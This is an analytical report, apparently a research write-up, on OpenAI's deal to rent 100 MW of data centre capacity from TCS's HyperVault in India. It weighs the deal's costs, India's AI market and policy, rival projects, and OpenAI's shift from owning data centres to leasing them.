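HyperVault expects to build for much less. Its first estimate, in October 2025, comes to about $0.5 billion per 100 MW. The later Hyderabad budget is up to $7.4 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026). That comes to up to $0.74 billion per 100 MW and covers what HyperVault and its partners expect to spend to "build and manage" the campus, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026).

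| 100 MW of IT load | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| HyperVault building, October 2025 estimate | $0.5 billion |
| HyperVault building, Hyderabad budget | $0.74 billion |
| HyperVault building plus servers and networks at Epoch AI's prices | $3.1 billion to $3.3 billion |
| Fully equipped site at Abilene's cost per MW | $3.8 billion |

On these figures, the building is about a sixth to a fifth of the cost of a working site in India. Whoever supplies the computers will spend at least roughly four times as much as HyperVault.

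The comparison assumes that HyperVault's megawatts are IT load, that the computers would cost the same as in Texas, with no Indian import taxes, and that chip prices have not changed since Epoch AI made its estimate. It also assumes that costs rise in proportion to size, although a single 100 MW phase may cost more per MW than a large campus. If the 100 MW is total power rather than IT load, the servers and networks would cost about $2 billion instead of $2.6 billion.

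The Hyderabad announcement does not specify whether its budget includes chips. The budget almost certainly excludes them for most of the campus, since by Epoch AI's figures $7.4 billion would buy less than 300 MW of servers and networks, even if none of it went to land or buildings.

Expanding to the full gigawatt would therefore require HyperVault to construct more buildings and someone to pay about $26 billion for computers.

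### Running models in India

OpenAI said it wanted the capacity in India so that its most advanced models would respond with less delay and the site would meet requirements on data residency, security and compliance. This would allow it to handle "mission-critical and government workloads". Mission-critical systems are those an organisation cannot operate without, such as a bank's payment system.

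Distance sets a minimum for latency. Abilene is about 14,000 km from Mumbai, and light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 km per second. A round trip therefore takes at least 0.14 seconds, and longer in practice because cables do not follow the shortest route. Someone waiting several seconds for a long written answer would hardly notice this delay. It matters more in spoken conversation and for AI agents that work through many steps in sequence, where 50 round trips would add at least seven seconds.

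Data residency is probably the stronger reason. OpenAI had offered since May 2025 to store some business customers' data in India, but that data could still leave the country when a model processed it. With AI chips in India, OpenAI could also process the data there, so customers whose rules forbid sending data abroad could use its models. However, OpenAI did not name a government customer or promise to process the chats of its more than 100 million weekly Indian ChatGPT users inside the country.

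All three reasons concern running models (inference), not training them. Inference benefits from being near users and their data. Training does not involve users, so a developer can do it wherever power is cheap and plentiful. It works best with a very large number of chips in one place. The first phase in India would have about an eighth of the IT load planned for Abilene.

TCS's wording leaves more room for training models as well as running them. Its phrase "next-generation AI workloads" covers both, and it markets HyperVault as a place to "train, run, and scale AI". The Economic Times had reported before the deal that OpenAI wanted to do both in India. The same chips can generally do both, and 100 MW would be ample for adapting an existing model to Indian languages or to one customer's needs. A full gigawatt on one campus would exceed Abilene's planned IT load and could train very large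 models. But OpenAI has publicly committed only to running models there, and the initial size suits that purpose.

### Why the deal includes software and training

The data centre was one part of a wider partnership. OpenAI and TCS will also develop AI agents for particular industries and sell them together, and TCS will install OpenAI's products for its clients around the world. TCS became the first organisation outside the United States to join OpenAI's certification scheme, which tests practical AI skills. Separately, TCS will work with the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, on training for young Indians and software toolkits for charities. They aim to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young people, but TCS's announcement gives no budget or deadline.

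TCS had wanted this kind of combination from the start. A source told Business Standard in December 2025 that TCS already had relationships with the big AI and cloud companies and now wanted to "bring that ecosystem to its data centre business". At an analyst meeting that month, Krithivasan said a cloud or AI company could sell alongside TCS, supply it and buy from it all at once. He said these overlapping ties created "stickiness", meaning partners would find it harder to leave, according to the transcript TCS (2025) filed with the stock exchanges.

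In April, Subramanian described the OpenAI deal as a model for others. She listed four parts to such a partnership: the AI company rents space from HyperVault, TCS uses the AI company's products, the two companies develop industry products together, and they jointly sell them. In a statement that TCS issued with its results, she called the investment in HyperVault "a catalyst" for the OpenAI partnership.

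That claim is plausible, but the data centre was not a condition for working with OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement lists HCLTech, an Indian IT competitor of TCS, as an existing partner. HyperVault probably got TCS a broader deal than it would otherwise have had, in which Tata pays OpenAI for software and OpenAI pays HyperVault rent.

For OpenAI, the main attraction besides the data centre capacity is access to TCS's clients. In March 2026, TCS had 66 clients that each paid it more than $100 million a year, and many large companies rely on it to choose and install their software. If TCS's programmers use Codex every day and hold OpenAI's certificates, they are more likely to recommend OpenAI's products and better able to install them. The Tata Group is also a large customer itself, even if only several thousand employees get ChatGPT Enterprise at first.

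Bundling software licences with data centre space makes the deal harder for outsiders to judge. TCS may be buying licences partly to secure OpenAI as a tenant, and OpenAI may be renting space partly to sell those licences. Either company could then accept a worse price on one part in return for a gain on the other. Investors cannot check this because neither company has disclosed any of the sums.

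The parts do not seem to depend on each other legally. The trade publication DataCenterNews Asia Pacific described the infrastructure agreement as separate from the rest, so the software partnership could probably continue if the data centre ran late. Neither side has announced exclusivity. Subramanian said in April that TCS was already working with OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Mistral, expected to announce a partnership with Anthropic soon, and was discussing data centre space with other AI companies.

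## India's bid to become an AI hub

When it announced the OpenAI deal, Tata Group promised that the new capacity would "position India as a global AI hub". A hub could be a country where many people use AI, one that hosts computing for the rest of the world, or one that makes its own models. India already has many users, and would have them without HyperVault. The deal does more to help India host computing, although 100 MW is small compared with what other companies are planning there. It does least to help India make its own models, because the new capacity will run OpenAI's.

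### Many users, little revenue

India was OpenAI's second-largest market in February 2026, when the company reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there. By November it had overtaken the United States. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told the Economic Times that India ranked first and that its weekly users had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). Singh gave no total for either month. If the January figure was near 100 million, India would now have about 200 million weekly users, but OpenAI has not published a number to confirm this.

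These users bring in little money. Indians made 16% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but generated less than 1% of in-app revenue, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). An Indian download therefore earned at most about 5% as much as a download elsewhere. Indians spend little on apps in general. Shivam (2026), in *India leads mobile app downloads, usage, but spending gap persists*, reported 6.2 billion app downloads in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over $300 million of in-app revenue, or about five cents per download, though that revenue was a third higher than a year earlier.

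In-app revenue understates what OpenAI earns in India because it excludes business contracts and subscriptions bought on the web. Free offers also reduced in-app revenue. ChatGPT Go, the cheap plan, cost ₹399 a month (about $4.50), but OpenAI gave a free year to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*. Google was offering 18 months of Gemini free to all 505 million Reliance Jio customers, the newsletter Roko's Basilisk reported.

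By late February 2026 OpenAI had closed its offer to new users, according to PoweredByAI's *India's AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users*. The first free years ran out in November, so it should soon be clearer how many Indians will pay. Singh described turning active users into subscribers as a challenge. OpenAI also has a way to earn from users who never subscribe. In August it said it would show advertisements to Indian users of the free and Go versions, according to Gupta (2026) in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*.

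At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and networks for 100 MW at the new site would cost about $2.6 billion, or $520 million a year over five years. As a rough estimate, OpenAI would need about 9.5 million consumers paying full price for Go subscriptions to cover that, before tax, rent and electricity. That is nearly a tenth of the weekly users it reported in February. Business and government customers, who pay more per person, are therefore important to the project, and TCS can help OpenAI reach them.

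### How much computing India has

On the October 2025 investor call, TCS's chief strategy officer, Mangesh Sathe, put India's installed data centre capacity at around 1.5 GW and said he expected it to reach 10 to 12 GW within five to seven years. The government's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) gives lower figures.

| | TCS, October 2025 | Indian government, February 2026 |
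|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | about 1.5 GW | about 1.28 GW of cloud data centres |
| Forecast | 10 to 12 GW in five to seven years | four to five times as much by 2030, or 5.1 to 6.4 GW |
| Implied growth per year | 31% to 52% | 32% to 50% |

The two forecasts imply almost the same rate of growth, although their figures look far apart because TCS started from a higher figure and looked further ahead. The government's range allows for either four or five years to 2030. Their agreement is weak evidence because TCS was explaining to investors why it should build data centres, and the government took its numbers from unnamed "industry estimates". Neither forecast is therefore independent of the companies that stand to gain from growth.

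The OpenAI deal looks much larger when compared with India's AI capacity alone. Deepesh Nanda, the energy specialist who appeared for TCS on the same call, said AI accounted for 2% to 4% of Indian data centre load, compared with 10% to 15% globally. If those shares apply to the 1.5 GW installed, India had only 30 to 60 MW of AI capacity in October 2025, and OpenAI's first phase would more than double it.

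The same figures raise a doubt about TCS's plans. Sathe saw plenty of room for new builders and expected AI's share in India to approach today's global level. But 10% to 15% of 10 to 12 GW is only 1 to 1.8 GW. HyperVault's planned gigawatt would take up more than half of that, and the other conglomerates are also building for AI. TCS's plan therefore makes sense only if AI's share rises well above 15%. Sathe did expect it to keep rising, as AI chips replace ordinary processors and the government needs its own capacity.

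India's data centre capacity is still small by world standards. OpenAI's Abilene campus alone should draw 1.2 GW when complete, almost as much as either source's total for India.

### Rival projects

Most of the rival commitments are in dollars, which makes them hard to compare with 100 MW. Google has committed $15 billion to AI infrastructure in India, according to Roko's Basilisk. Microsoft announced $17.5 billion over four years in December 2025. The same month, Amazon announced more than $35 billion by 2030, though its figure covers all its Indian businesses, including retail. In February 2026 the Adani Group, an Indian ports and energy conglomerate, announced $100 billion for AI data centres by 2035.

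A fully equipped 100 MW site in India would cost somewhat over $3 billion at Epoch AI's prices for servers. Google's investment would pay for four or five such sites. OpenAI's first phase is closer in size to the $4.4 billion data centre that the IT company HCLTech plans to build in the eastern state of Odisha. Hsiao (2026) reported HCLTech's plan in July in *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center*.

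In February the government counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way in India and another $90 billion announced. Four months later, *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) said that more than $400 billion had "flowed into" India's AI ecosystem in a year. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy more than 10 GW of fully equipped data centres, around seven times what the country had. Companies cannot have spent that much in a year, so most of the figure must be pledges.

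The closest match to OpenAI's deal is the lease Meta signed with Reliance in June 2026 for 168 MW of data centre capacity at Jamnagar (Reliance Industries, *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat*, 2026). Reliance had earlier discussed running OpenAI's models there.

| | OpenAI and TCS | Meta and Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 100 MW | 168 MW |
| Growth | up to 1 GW | "option to scale", with no upper figure |
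| Site | not named in the announcements | Jamnagar, Gujarat |
| Delivery | no date | within two years |
| Landlord's work | initially the building, power and cooling | design, construction, utilities, renewable power, network and operations |
| Stated purpose | running OpenAI's models in India | Meta's global infrastructure |

In both deals, an American AI company rents from an Indian conglomerate, starting with a modest phase that may expand later. Unlike OpenAI and TCS, Meta and Reliance disclosed a location and a deadline. Reliance is also further ahead with construction. Its wider campus was due to start operating in the second half of 2026, before Meta's part of it in about 2028, according to Semiconductor For You's *Ambani Bets Big on AI*.

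The Meta deal is also better evidence that India could become a global hub. Reliance said that the site would serve Meta's worldwide operations, although Meta (2026) put more stress on bringing its products closer to Indian users. OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting capacity in India (shorter delays, data residency and Indian government work) all concern customers inside the country. Serving only those customers improves India's own supply of AI without making the country a global hub.

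### A tax holiday until 2047

The Indian government wants foreign companies to serve customers worldwide from India, and has changed its tax law to encourage them. A company that runs its service on computers in another country may have to pay tax there on part of its profits. Under India's 2026–27 budget, foreign cloud companies using Indian data centres will pay no Indian tax on income from customers outside India until March 2047. Parliament has since enacted the measure in the Finance Act 2026, according to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*.

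The exemption has several conditions:

- The government must formally name the foreign company as eligible, and the IT ministry must approve the data centre.
- An Indian company must own and operate the data centre.
- The foreign company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays Indian tax on its profits.

The data centre's Indian owner also pays tax as usual. If that owner belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the tax office will accept a declared profit of 15% on its costs without detailed checks. An Indian subsidiary that spent ₹100 crore running a data centre would bill its foreign parent ₹115 crore and pay tax on the ₹15 crore. This lets a company such as Google or Amazon build its own data centres through an Indian subsidiary and still claim the exemption.

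OpenAI's arrangement with TCS seems to fit these rules, since an Indian company will own the building and OpenAI will rent it. The chips may be a problem, however, because a foreign company cannot claim the exemption if it owns or runs any of the data centre's physical equipment, according to India Briefing's *Budget 2026 Explainer*. HyperVault's first data centres will be passive, so someone else has to supply the computers. If the computers count as part of the data centre, OpenAI could lose the exemption by buying them itself. It could avoid this by renting them from an Indian company.

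The tax holiday may matter little to OpenAI at first, because it covers income from abroad and the site serves mainly Indian customers. It would become valuable if OpenAI expanded towards 1 GW and used the extra capacity for users in other countries. OpenAI did not mention the tax holiday when it announced the deal on 18 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The government had published its explanation of the policy four days earlier.

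### Electricity, water and jobs

A data centre with an IT load of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.3 would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it ran constantly at full power. The 10 to 12 GW that TCS expects nationally would use 90 to 105 TWh, or roughly 5% to 6% of the electricity India now generates. That share is manageable for the country as a whole, but data centres cluster around a few cities and need power all night, when solar panels produce nothing.

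TCS does not expect electricity to hold it back. On the October call, Nanda praised the Indian grid and said that large batteries could now improve a site's supply at low cost. Kawaljeet Saluja, an analyst, asked whether renewable power would save money, since local distributors charge a fee to carry it. Nanda replied that it would still be cheaper after all such costs. He gave no prices, and HyperVault had not yet built anything, so investors could not check his claim.

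Meta's plan for Jamnagar is more substantial, but it addresses a slightly different concern. Reliance will supply the site with renewable power, and Meta will pay the full cost of its energy and water, which should keep those costs off other customers' bills. Meta has also contracted 925 MW of new solar and wind projects in India, all outside Gujarat, which will produce on average only a fraction of that capacity. These projects help Meta offset its emissions but do not supply Jamnagar directly.

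A data centre's water use depends on how it gets rid of heat. HyperVault plans to cool its chips mostly with liquid, which can circulate in a closed loop and use very little water. The heat must then be released outside the building, either by cooling towers, which evaporate water, or by dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and use more electricity. If a site removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation, it would lose about 3.6 million litres of water a day.

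Reliance will cool its Jamnagar site with desalinated seawater to avoid drawing on fresh water. This is possible because Jamnagar is near the coast. Hyderabad, where HyperVault later announced its campus, is far inland and would need another solution.

A harder objection to answer is that data centres create few permanent jobs. Building one takes a large workforce, but running one takes few people for the money involved. OpenAI, Tata, Reliance and Meta all announced their deals without saying how many permanent jobs the sites would create. Much of the investment will also leave the country, because the chips cost several times as much as the building and India does not make them. The government is trying to keep more of such spending in India. Its 2026–27 budget raised the allocation for making electronic components from about ₹22,000 crore to ₹40,000 crore and set aside ₹1,000 crore for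 a new phase of the national semiconductor programme. Neither measure will produce advanced AI chips in time for OpenAI's first phase.

The better argument that data centres will create jobs is that they might bring work to other businesses. Sathe hoped that TCS could use what it learned to sell data centre services in the United States and Europe, where companies are building far more of them. India already exports more than $220 billion of IT services a year, so even a small gain there could add more jobs than the sites do. But the productivity gains that TCS expects from AI could also shrink the IT services industry.

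### Making models in India

India is weaker at making AI models than at using them. It has plenty of AI talent, and the government's AI mission gives start-ups and universities access to computing power. Yet the country was "continuing to play catch-up" on a model of its own, according to a BBC article reposted as Peak XV's *CONNECTING THE DOTS*.

OpenAI's 100 MW will not change that directly, because OpenAI will use it to run models it has developed elsewhere. The deal could still help, since Indian developers could rent space that HyperVault's anchor customers don't use, and Tata's engineers will gain experience of running very large AI systems. But a start-up building an Indian chatbot has to compete with ChatGPT and Gemini, which many Indians have been getting free, and faster local service will make ChatGPT more attractive.

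HCLTech's project is closer to what a country would need to make its own AI models. The company is working with the Odisha government and Sarvam, an Indian start-up that develops its own models, and will build at the Sovereign AI Park. Like OpenAI's deal, the project was only a plan when HCLTech announced it.

### Can an American company's capacity be sovereign?

OpenAI, too, presented its agreement with Tata as the foundation of India's "sovereign AI infrastructure", designed for "long-term domestic capability". TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, had used "sovereign" more narrowly in 2025, to mean that all the data and computing would stay in India.

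The site qualifies under that narrower definition if OpenAI keeps the processing there, which Indian law does not generally require. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, companies that handle personal data must process it lawfully, protect it and report breaches, according to Chambers' *data centre sez framework under the finance bill 2026*. The Act lets the government block transfers to particular countries, but it does not generally require personal data to stay in India. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, the central bank has required payment companies to store their data in India since 2018. Demand for local processing will therefore come mainly from regulated industries, government departments and cautious businesses.

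OpenAI can already meet some customers' data residency requirements in India without HyperVault. By November 2026, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock was offering OpenAI's models with processing inside India, according to 杨. HyperVault would, however, give OpenAI much more capacity and more control over it.

Data that an American company stores in India is still subject to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant or court order make an American company hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. OpenAI would also keep control of the models. It could change them, raise prices or withdraw the service, and the US government could restrict exports of the chips. An Indian ministry that relied on ChatGPT would face all of these risks even if the servers were in India.

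Samir Seksaria, TCS's finance chief, mentioned "enterprise or sovereign" use only for capacity left over by the anchor tenant. TCS also has a sovereign cloud business, which sells computing to Indian companies and public bodies and will use HyperVault's data centres as it grows. That business is more accurately called sovereign than OpenAI's 100 MW is, because an Indian company runs both the service and the building.

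In OpenAI's favour, most Indian customers are choosing between ChatGPT run in India and ChatGPT run abroad, not between ChatGPT and an Indian model of the same quality. Local processing gives Indian courts and regulators a site they can inspect and an Indian landlord they can give orders to. It also protects customers from failures in undersea cables. If OpenAI left, the building and its grid connection would remain for another tenant. The chips might not, since neither company has said who will own them.

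## OpenAI's turn from owning data centres to renting them, 2026

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centres, but gave up because it could not borrow on good terms. When it announced the Indian deal in February 2026, it owned none. Later that year it leased a huge campus in Ohio and announced another campus in Georgia that it plans to develop itself.

### Why OpenAI gave up on ownership

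After the White House announcement in January 2025, OpenAI staff travelled around the United States looking for sites that could each support 800 MW to 1.2 GW. They favoured places where a lot of power would become available in 2026 or 2027. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI.

OpenAI's plan to own data centres did not go ahead. The company found that it would pay a large premium to borrow on its own, according to a February 2026 report by The Information, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Chen wrote in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* that lenders were wary of a business that was burning cash and had no proven long-term model. They had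 good reason to be wary, since OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to the leaked audited accounts that Tolomia (2026) covered in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*.

The Information relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly confirmed the change of direction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying the company was putting partnerships first to keep its balance sheet lean. Owning data centres remained a long-term goal, according to Chen.

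OpenAI kept some control over the buildings it rents. It shares cost overruns and savings with Oracle under their 4.5 GW agreement. OpenAI and SoftBank both wanted to control the site in Milam County, Texas, which was to have been OpenAI's first self-built data centre. Under their compromise, OpenAI decides how to group, cool and power the chips. OpenAI also owns part of its landlord there, SB Energy, in which it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January 2026.

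### How a tenant's credit affects the cost

A developer usually borrows most of the cost of a data centre and repays the loan from the rent, so the lender cares about whether the tenant will still be paying in ten or twenty years. If a lender sees a 5% chance each year that the tenant will stop paying, and expects to lose 60% of the loan if that happens, its expected loss is 5% × 60% = 3% of the loan a year. It therefore needs to charge about three percentage points more interest than it would if the tenant were perfectly safe.

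The table shows how those three points add up on a $10 billion loan repaid in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. The interest rates are only illustrative.

| | Safe tenant | Risky tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6% | 9% |
| Yearly payment | $872 million | $1,095 million |
| Total repaid | $17.4 billion | $21.9 billion |

The same building costs $4.5 billion more with the risky tenant, and the developer will try to recover that through the rent. If Oracle signs the lease and rents the capacity on to OpenAI, the developer can borrow at closer to the lower rate. Oracle then carries the risk, because it still owes the rent if OpenAI stops paying. Oracle can do only a limited amount of this. Tom's Hardware reported that by March 2026 Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt to fund its Stargate commitments, and that its free cash flow had turned negative.

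Nvidia is using its credit to back the campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI leased from SB Energy in August 2026. The campus is to have 8 GW of IT load, or around 10 GW of total power. NVIDIA (2026) put the lease at 20 years, but Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported 10. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. The project therefore needed a guarantor, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre*.

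Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for about the first 4.25 GW, and part of the buildings' value. It capped the guarantee at $105 billion after considering roughly $250 billion, according to Hong (2026) in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would have to try to find another tenant or sell the site before Nvidia owed anything, the Free Press Journal reported.

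OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for whatever it pays out, according to The State of AI, a newsletter that examined Nvidia's regulatory filing. The promise gives Nvidia little protection, because Nvidia would need the money only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

Critics call the arrangement circular because Nvidia, which will be the only chip supplier for the first phase, is helping to create demand for its own product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that "OpenAI will pay the lease". That is true if things go well, but Nvidia is still taking on a large risk so that its customer can house the chips it buys. A lender with no chips to sell might not have accepted that risk at the same price.

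### The dropped expansion at Abilene

OpenAI had planned to expand its flagship campus at Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. In early March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had scrapped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering the site instead, and Nvidia had helped bring the company into talks with the developer, Crusoe.

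On 9 March, Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational and that it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5 GW commitment. Tom's Hardware pointed out that neither statement addressed whether the expansion was still going ahead.

That month, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Microsoft then took the site, where Crusoe will build two data centre buildings and a 900 MW power plant, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026).

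Katti confirmed the decision but did not mention financing, so that part of Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI had planned to rent the expansion rather than own it, so dropping it shows that the company will also give up rented capacity, at least before it has signed for it.

### Had the strategy changed?

In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture with SoftBank and Oracle in favour of large deals with individual partners. One person involved said OpenAI had "sidelined first-party data centres", meaning those it would own. OpenAI told the newspaper that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

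The joint venture had already been a shell for months. Some partners felt misled after OpenAI pulled back from projects in Britain and Norway. Developers, like lenders, were now considering OpenAI's ability to pay, and one source preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

OpenAI responded on 29 April in a statement that also declared its 10 GW goal met. "Our strategy has not changed because the reality has not changed," OpenAI wrote. But it described the strategy as obtaining more computing power, and added that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". That wording allows for a complete switch from owning to renting, so the reply does not contradict the Financial Times's main point.

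The 10 GW claim is plausible. According to Chen, OpenAI had secured about 7.5 GW by the end of 2025. OpenAI said in April that it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days, which brings the total to about 10.5 GW. It also called itself "ahead of schedule", which is true of its public deadline of 2029, but it had missed an earlier target of securing the full 10 GW by the end of 2025.

### Secured capacity and running capacity

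OpenAI counts capacity as secured years before anyone can use it. Epoch AI's April 2026 survey reports the status of each of the seven American sites. Its figures are for total power, including cooling.

| Site | Running, April 2026 | Planned | Expected completion | Developer | Owner of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | late 2026 | Crusoe | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 2.0 GW | late 2028 | Vantage | Oracle |
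| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 2.2 GW | late 2028 | STACK | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 1.2 GW | late 2028 | SB Energy | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 1.3 GW | late 2028 | Vantage | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 1.4 GW | late 2028 | Related Digital | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | under 0.3 GW | unknown | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank |

OpenAI will use all seven sites, but other companies are building them and, according to announcements from 2025, will also own the computers.

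OpenAI was using much more computing power than Abilene could supply. It put its total capacity for 2025 at roughly 1.9 GW, more than three times the previous year's, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. Abilene's 0.6 GW is about a third of that, and the rest came from other suppliers, including Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon.

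Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach its full 1.2 GW in the third quarter of 2026, while O'Brien reported that Crusoe would finish the last buildings there by the end of the year. Developers planned to hand over the first buildings in Shackelford and Milam counties in late 2026, but the computers then take time to install and start. So even if developers met every date, the seven sites would end the year with little more than 1.2 GW running.

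Meanwhile, the amount of power OpenAI had secured roughly doubled. The Ohio campus adds around 10 GW of total power, and the Georgia project would add 3.2 GW. If neither was already part of the April total, OpenAI has now secured more than 20 GW in the United States. Neither new site will open before 2028, and Ohio will start with only 800 MW.

### The Georgia project

OpenAI announced Project Camellia, in Effingham County near Savannah, on 22 July 2026. It is the first data centre whose design and development OpenAI will lead, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). OpenAI is also contracting for 3.2 GW of electricity from the utility Georgia Power, in phases between 2028 and 2032. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure and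 service.

The power agreement runs for 25 years and lets Georgia Power cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). County leaders valued the project at $20 billion, while Katti expected it to cost more than $30 billion. Even the higher figure probably excludes most of the computers. By Epoch AI's estimate, servers and networks for 3.2 GW would cost about $83 billion, or about $64 billion if the 3.2 GW also covers cooling and other overhead, at a PUE (the ratio of total power to computing power) of 1.3.

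OpenAI's Georgia project suggests that the company has not entirely given up building data centres. OpenAI is taking on the land, the design and a 25-year power contract, which a company that only wanted to rent would leave to a developer. This gives it control over the schedule and makes it less dependent on a landlord's priorities, but its costs also start well before the computers generate revenue.

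It is less clear that OpenAI will own the campus. In July OpenAI had not chosen a financing or development partner, and it listed the financing and the "operating model" among the matters still to settle. It could sell the finished buildings to investors and lease them back, or bring in a majority owner as it did at Milam County. The project fits Friar's description of ownership as a long-term goal, but although OpenAI has taken on a developer's work, it has not yet shown that it can borrow as developers do.

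### Can OpenAI pay for what it has promised?

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, and its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million. It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term deals to rent data centres and chips. The Information found these figures in the company's financial statements, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026).

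This is legitimate. A company generally records a lease as a liability only once it can use the property, and many cloud contracts count as services rather than leases. A company can therefore commit years in advance to paying for computing without showing any debt. The developers and cloud companies that borrow to supply the computing record that debt on their own balance sheets.

The $665 billion calls for some caution because Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI*, noted that the figures appeared to be unaudited. The number also matches a forecast The Information reported in February, when OpenAI raised its expected spending on computing through 2030 from $450 billion. If the figure is that forecast, part of it may not be binding, and OpenAI could reduce that part without renegotiating contracts.

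OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September 2026, up 77% in a year, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If the $665 billion fell due evenly between April 2026 and the end of 2030, OpenAI would owe about $140 billion a year, nearly three times that revenue. Some contracts probably run longer, which would lower the yearly bill, but the $665 billion figure dates from March, before the Ohio lease.

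Investors have covered the gap so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and another $11 billion in November, with up to $9 billion more expected in the same round. It plans to list its shares in 2027. Companies going public normally have to describe their largest commitments, but OpenAI filed its first documents confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

The published accounts of these commitments do not mention India. Dina lists Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Stargate and the cloud company Fluidstack as the sources of OpenAI's capacity, but not TCS or HyperVault. This omission is weak evidence about whether the Indian contract is binding, because the rent would be too small to stand out. If HyperVault earned its target return of 17% a year over 15 years, OpenAI would pay it roughly $95 million to $140 million a year before electricity and other running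 costs. Over the 15 years, that comes to about $2 billion at most, or 0.3% of the $665 billion.

### What the change means for India

The Indian deal was a rental arrangement from the start, like the one OpenAI had earlier discussed with Reliance. The reports in February and April 2026 that OpenAI had given up on owning data centres therefore did not affect the Indian plan.

OpenAI's weak credit matters less for HyperVault's first building than it does in Ohio. The building should cost $500 million to $740 million, so even if HyperVault borrowed the whole amount, three extra percentage points of interest would add only $11 million to $17 million a year over a 20-year loan. TCS also has billions of dollars of its own to invest. Neither company has announced an outside guarantor like Nvidia, and a project of this size may not need one.

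The computers are harder to finance. If they cost $2.6 billion, repaid over five years, the same three percentage points of interest would add about $50 million a year, and they may cost more than that. According to Hong, Nvidia now puts the full cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, well above Epoch AI's $38 billion. By Nvidia's estimate, 100 MW would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, nearly all of it for things HyperVault does not plan to supply at first. Nvidia might lend some of the money, since it has discussed financing OpenAI's chip purchases for the Ohio campus.

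The dropped expansion at Abilene suggests that growth beyond the first 100 MW in India may not happen. OpenAI gave up 900 MW at Abilene, next to a campus that was already running and with a developer it knew. The possible growth in India is also 900 MW, but on less certain terms and in a country where OpenAI earns much less per user. HyperVault builds only for committed customers, so if OpenAI's needs or finances change again, the later phases will most likely go to another customer or not be built.

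## OpenAI's other overseas sites and how the Indian deal compares

By the time OpenAI signed with TCS in February 2026, it had announced data centre plans in at least six countries besides India and the United States. The largest project, in Abu Dhabi, had finished buildings by December 2026 but was not yet running. OpenAI had paused its British project. In Norway, it had dropped plans to rent computing capacity directly and expected to get it through Microsoft instead. Plans in Argentina had not gone beyond a letter of intent by May.

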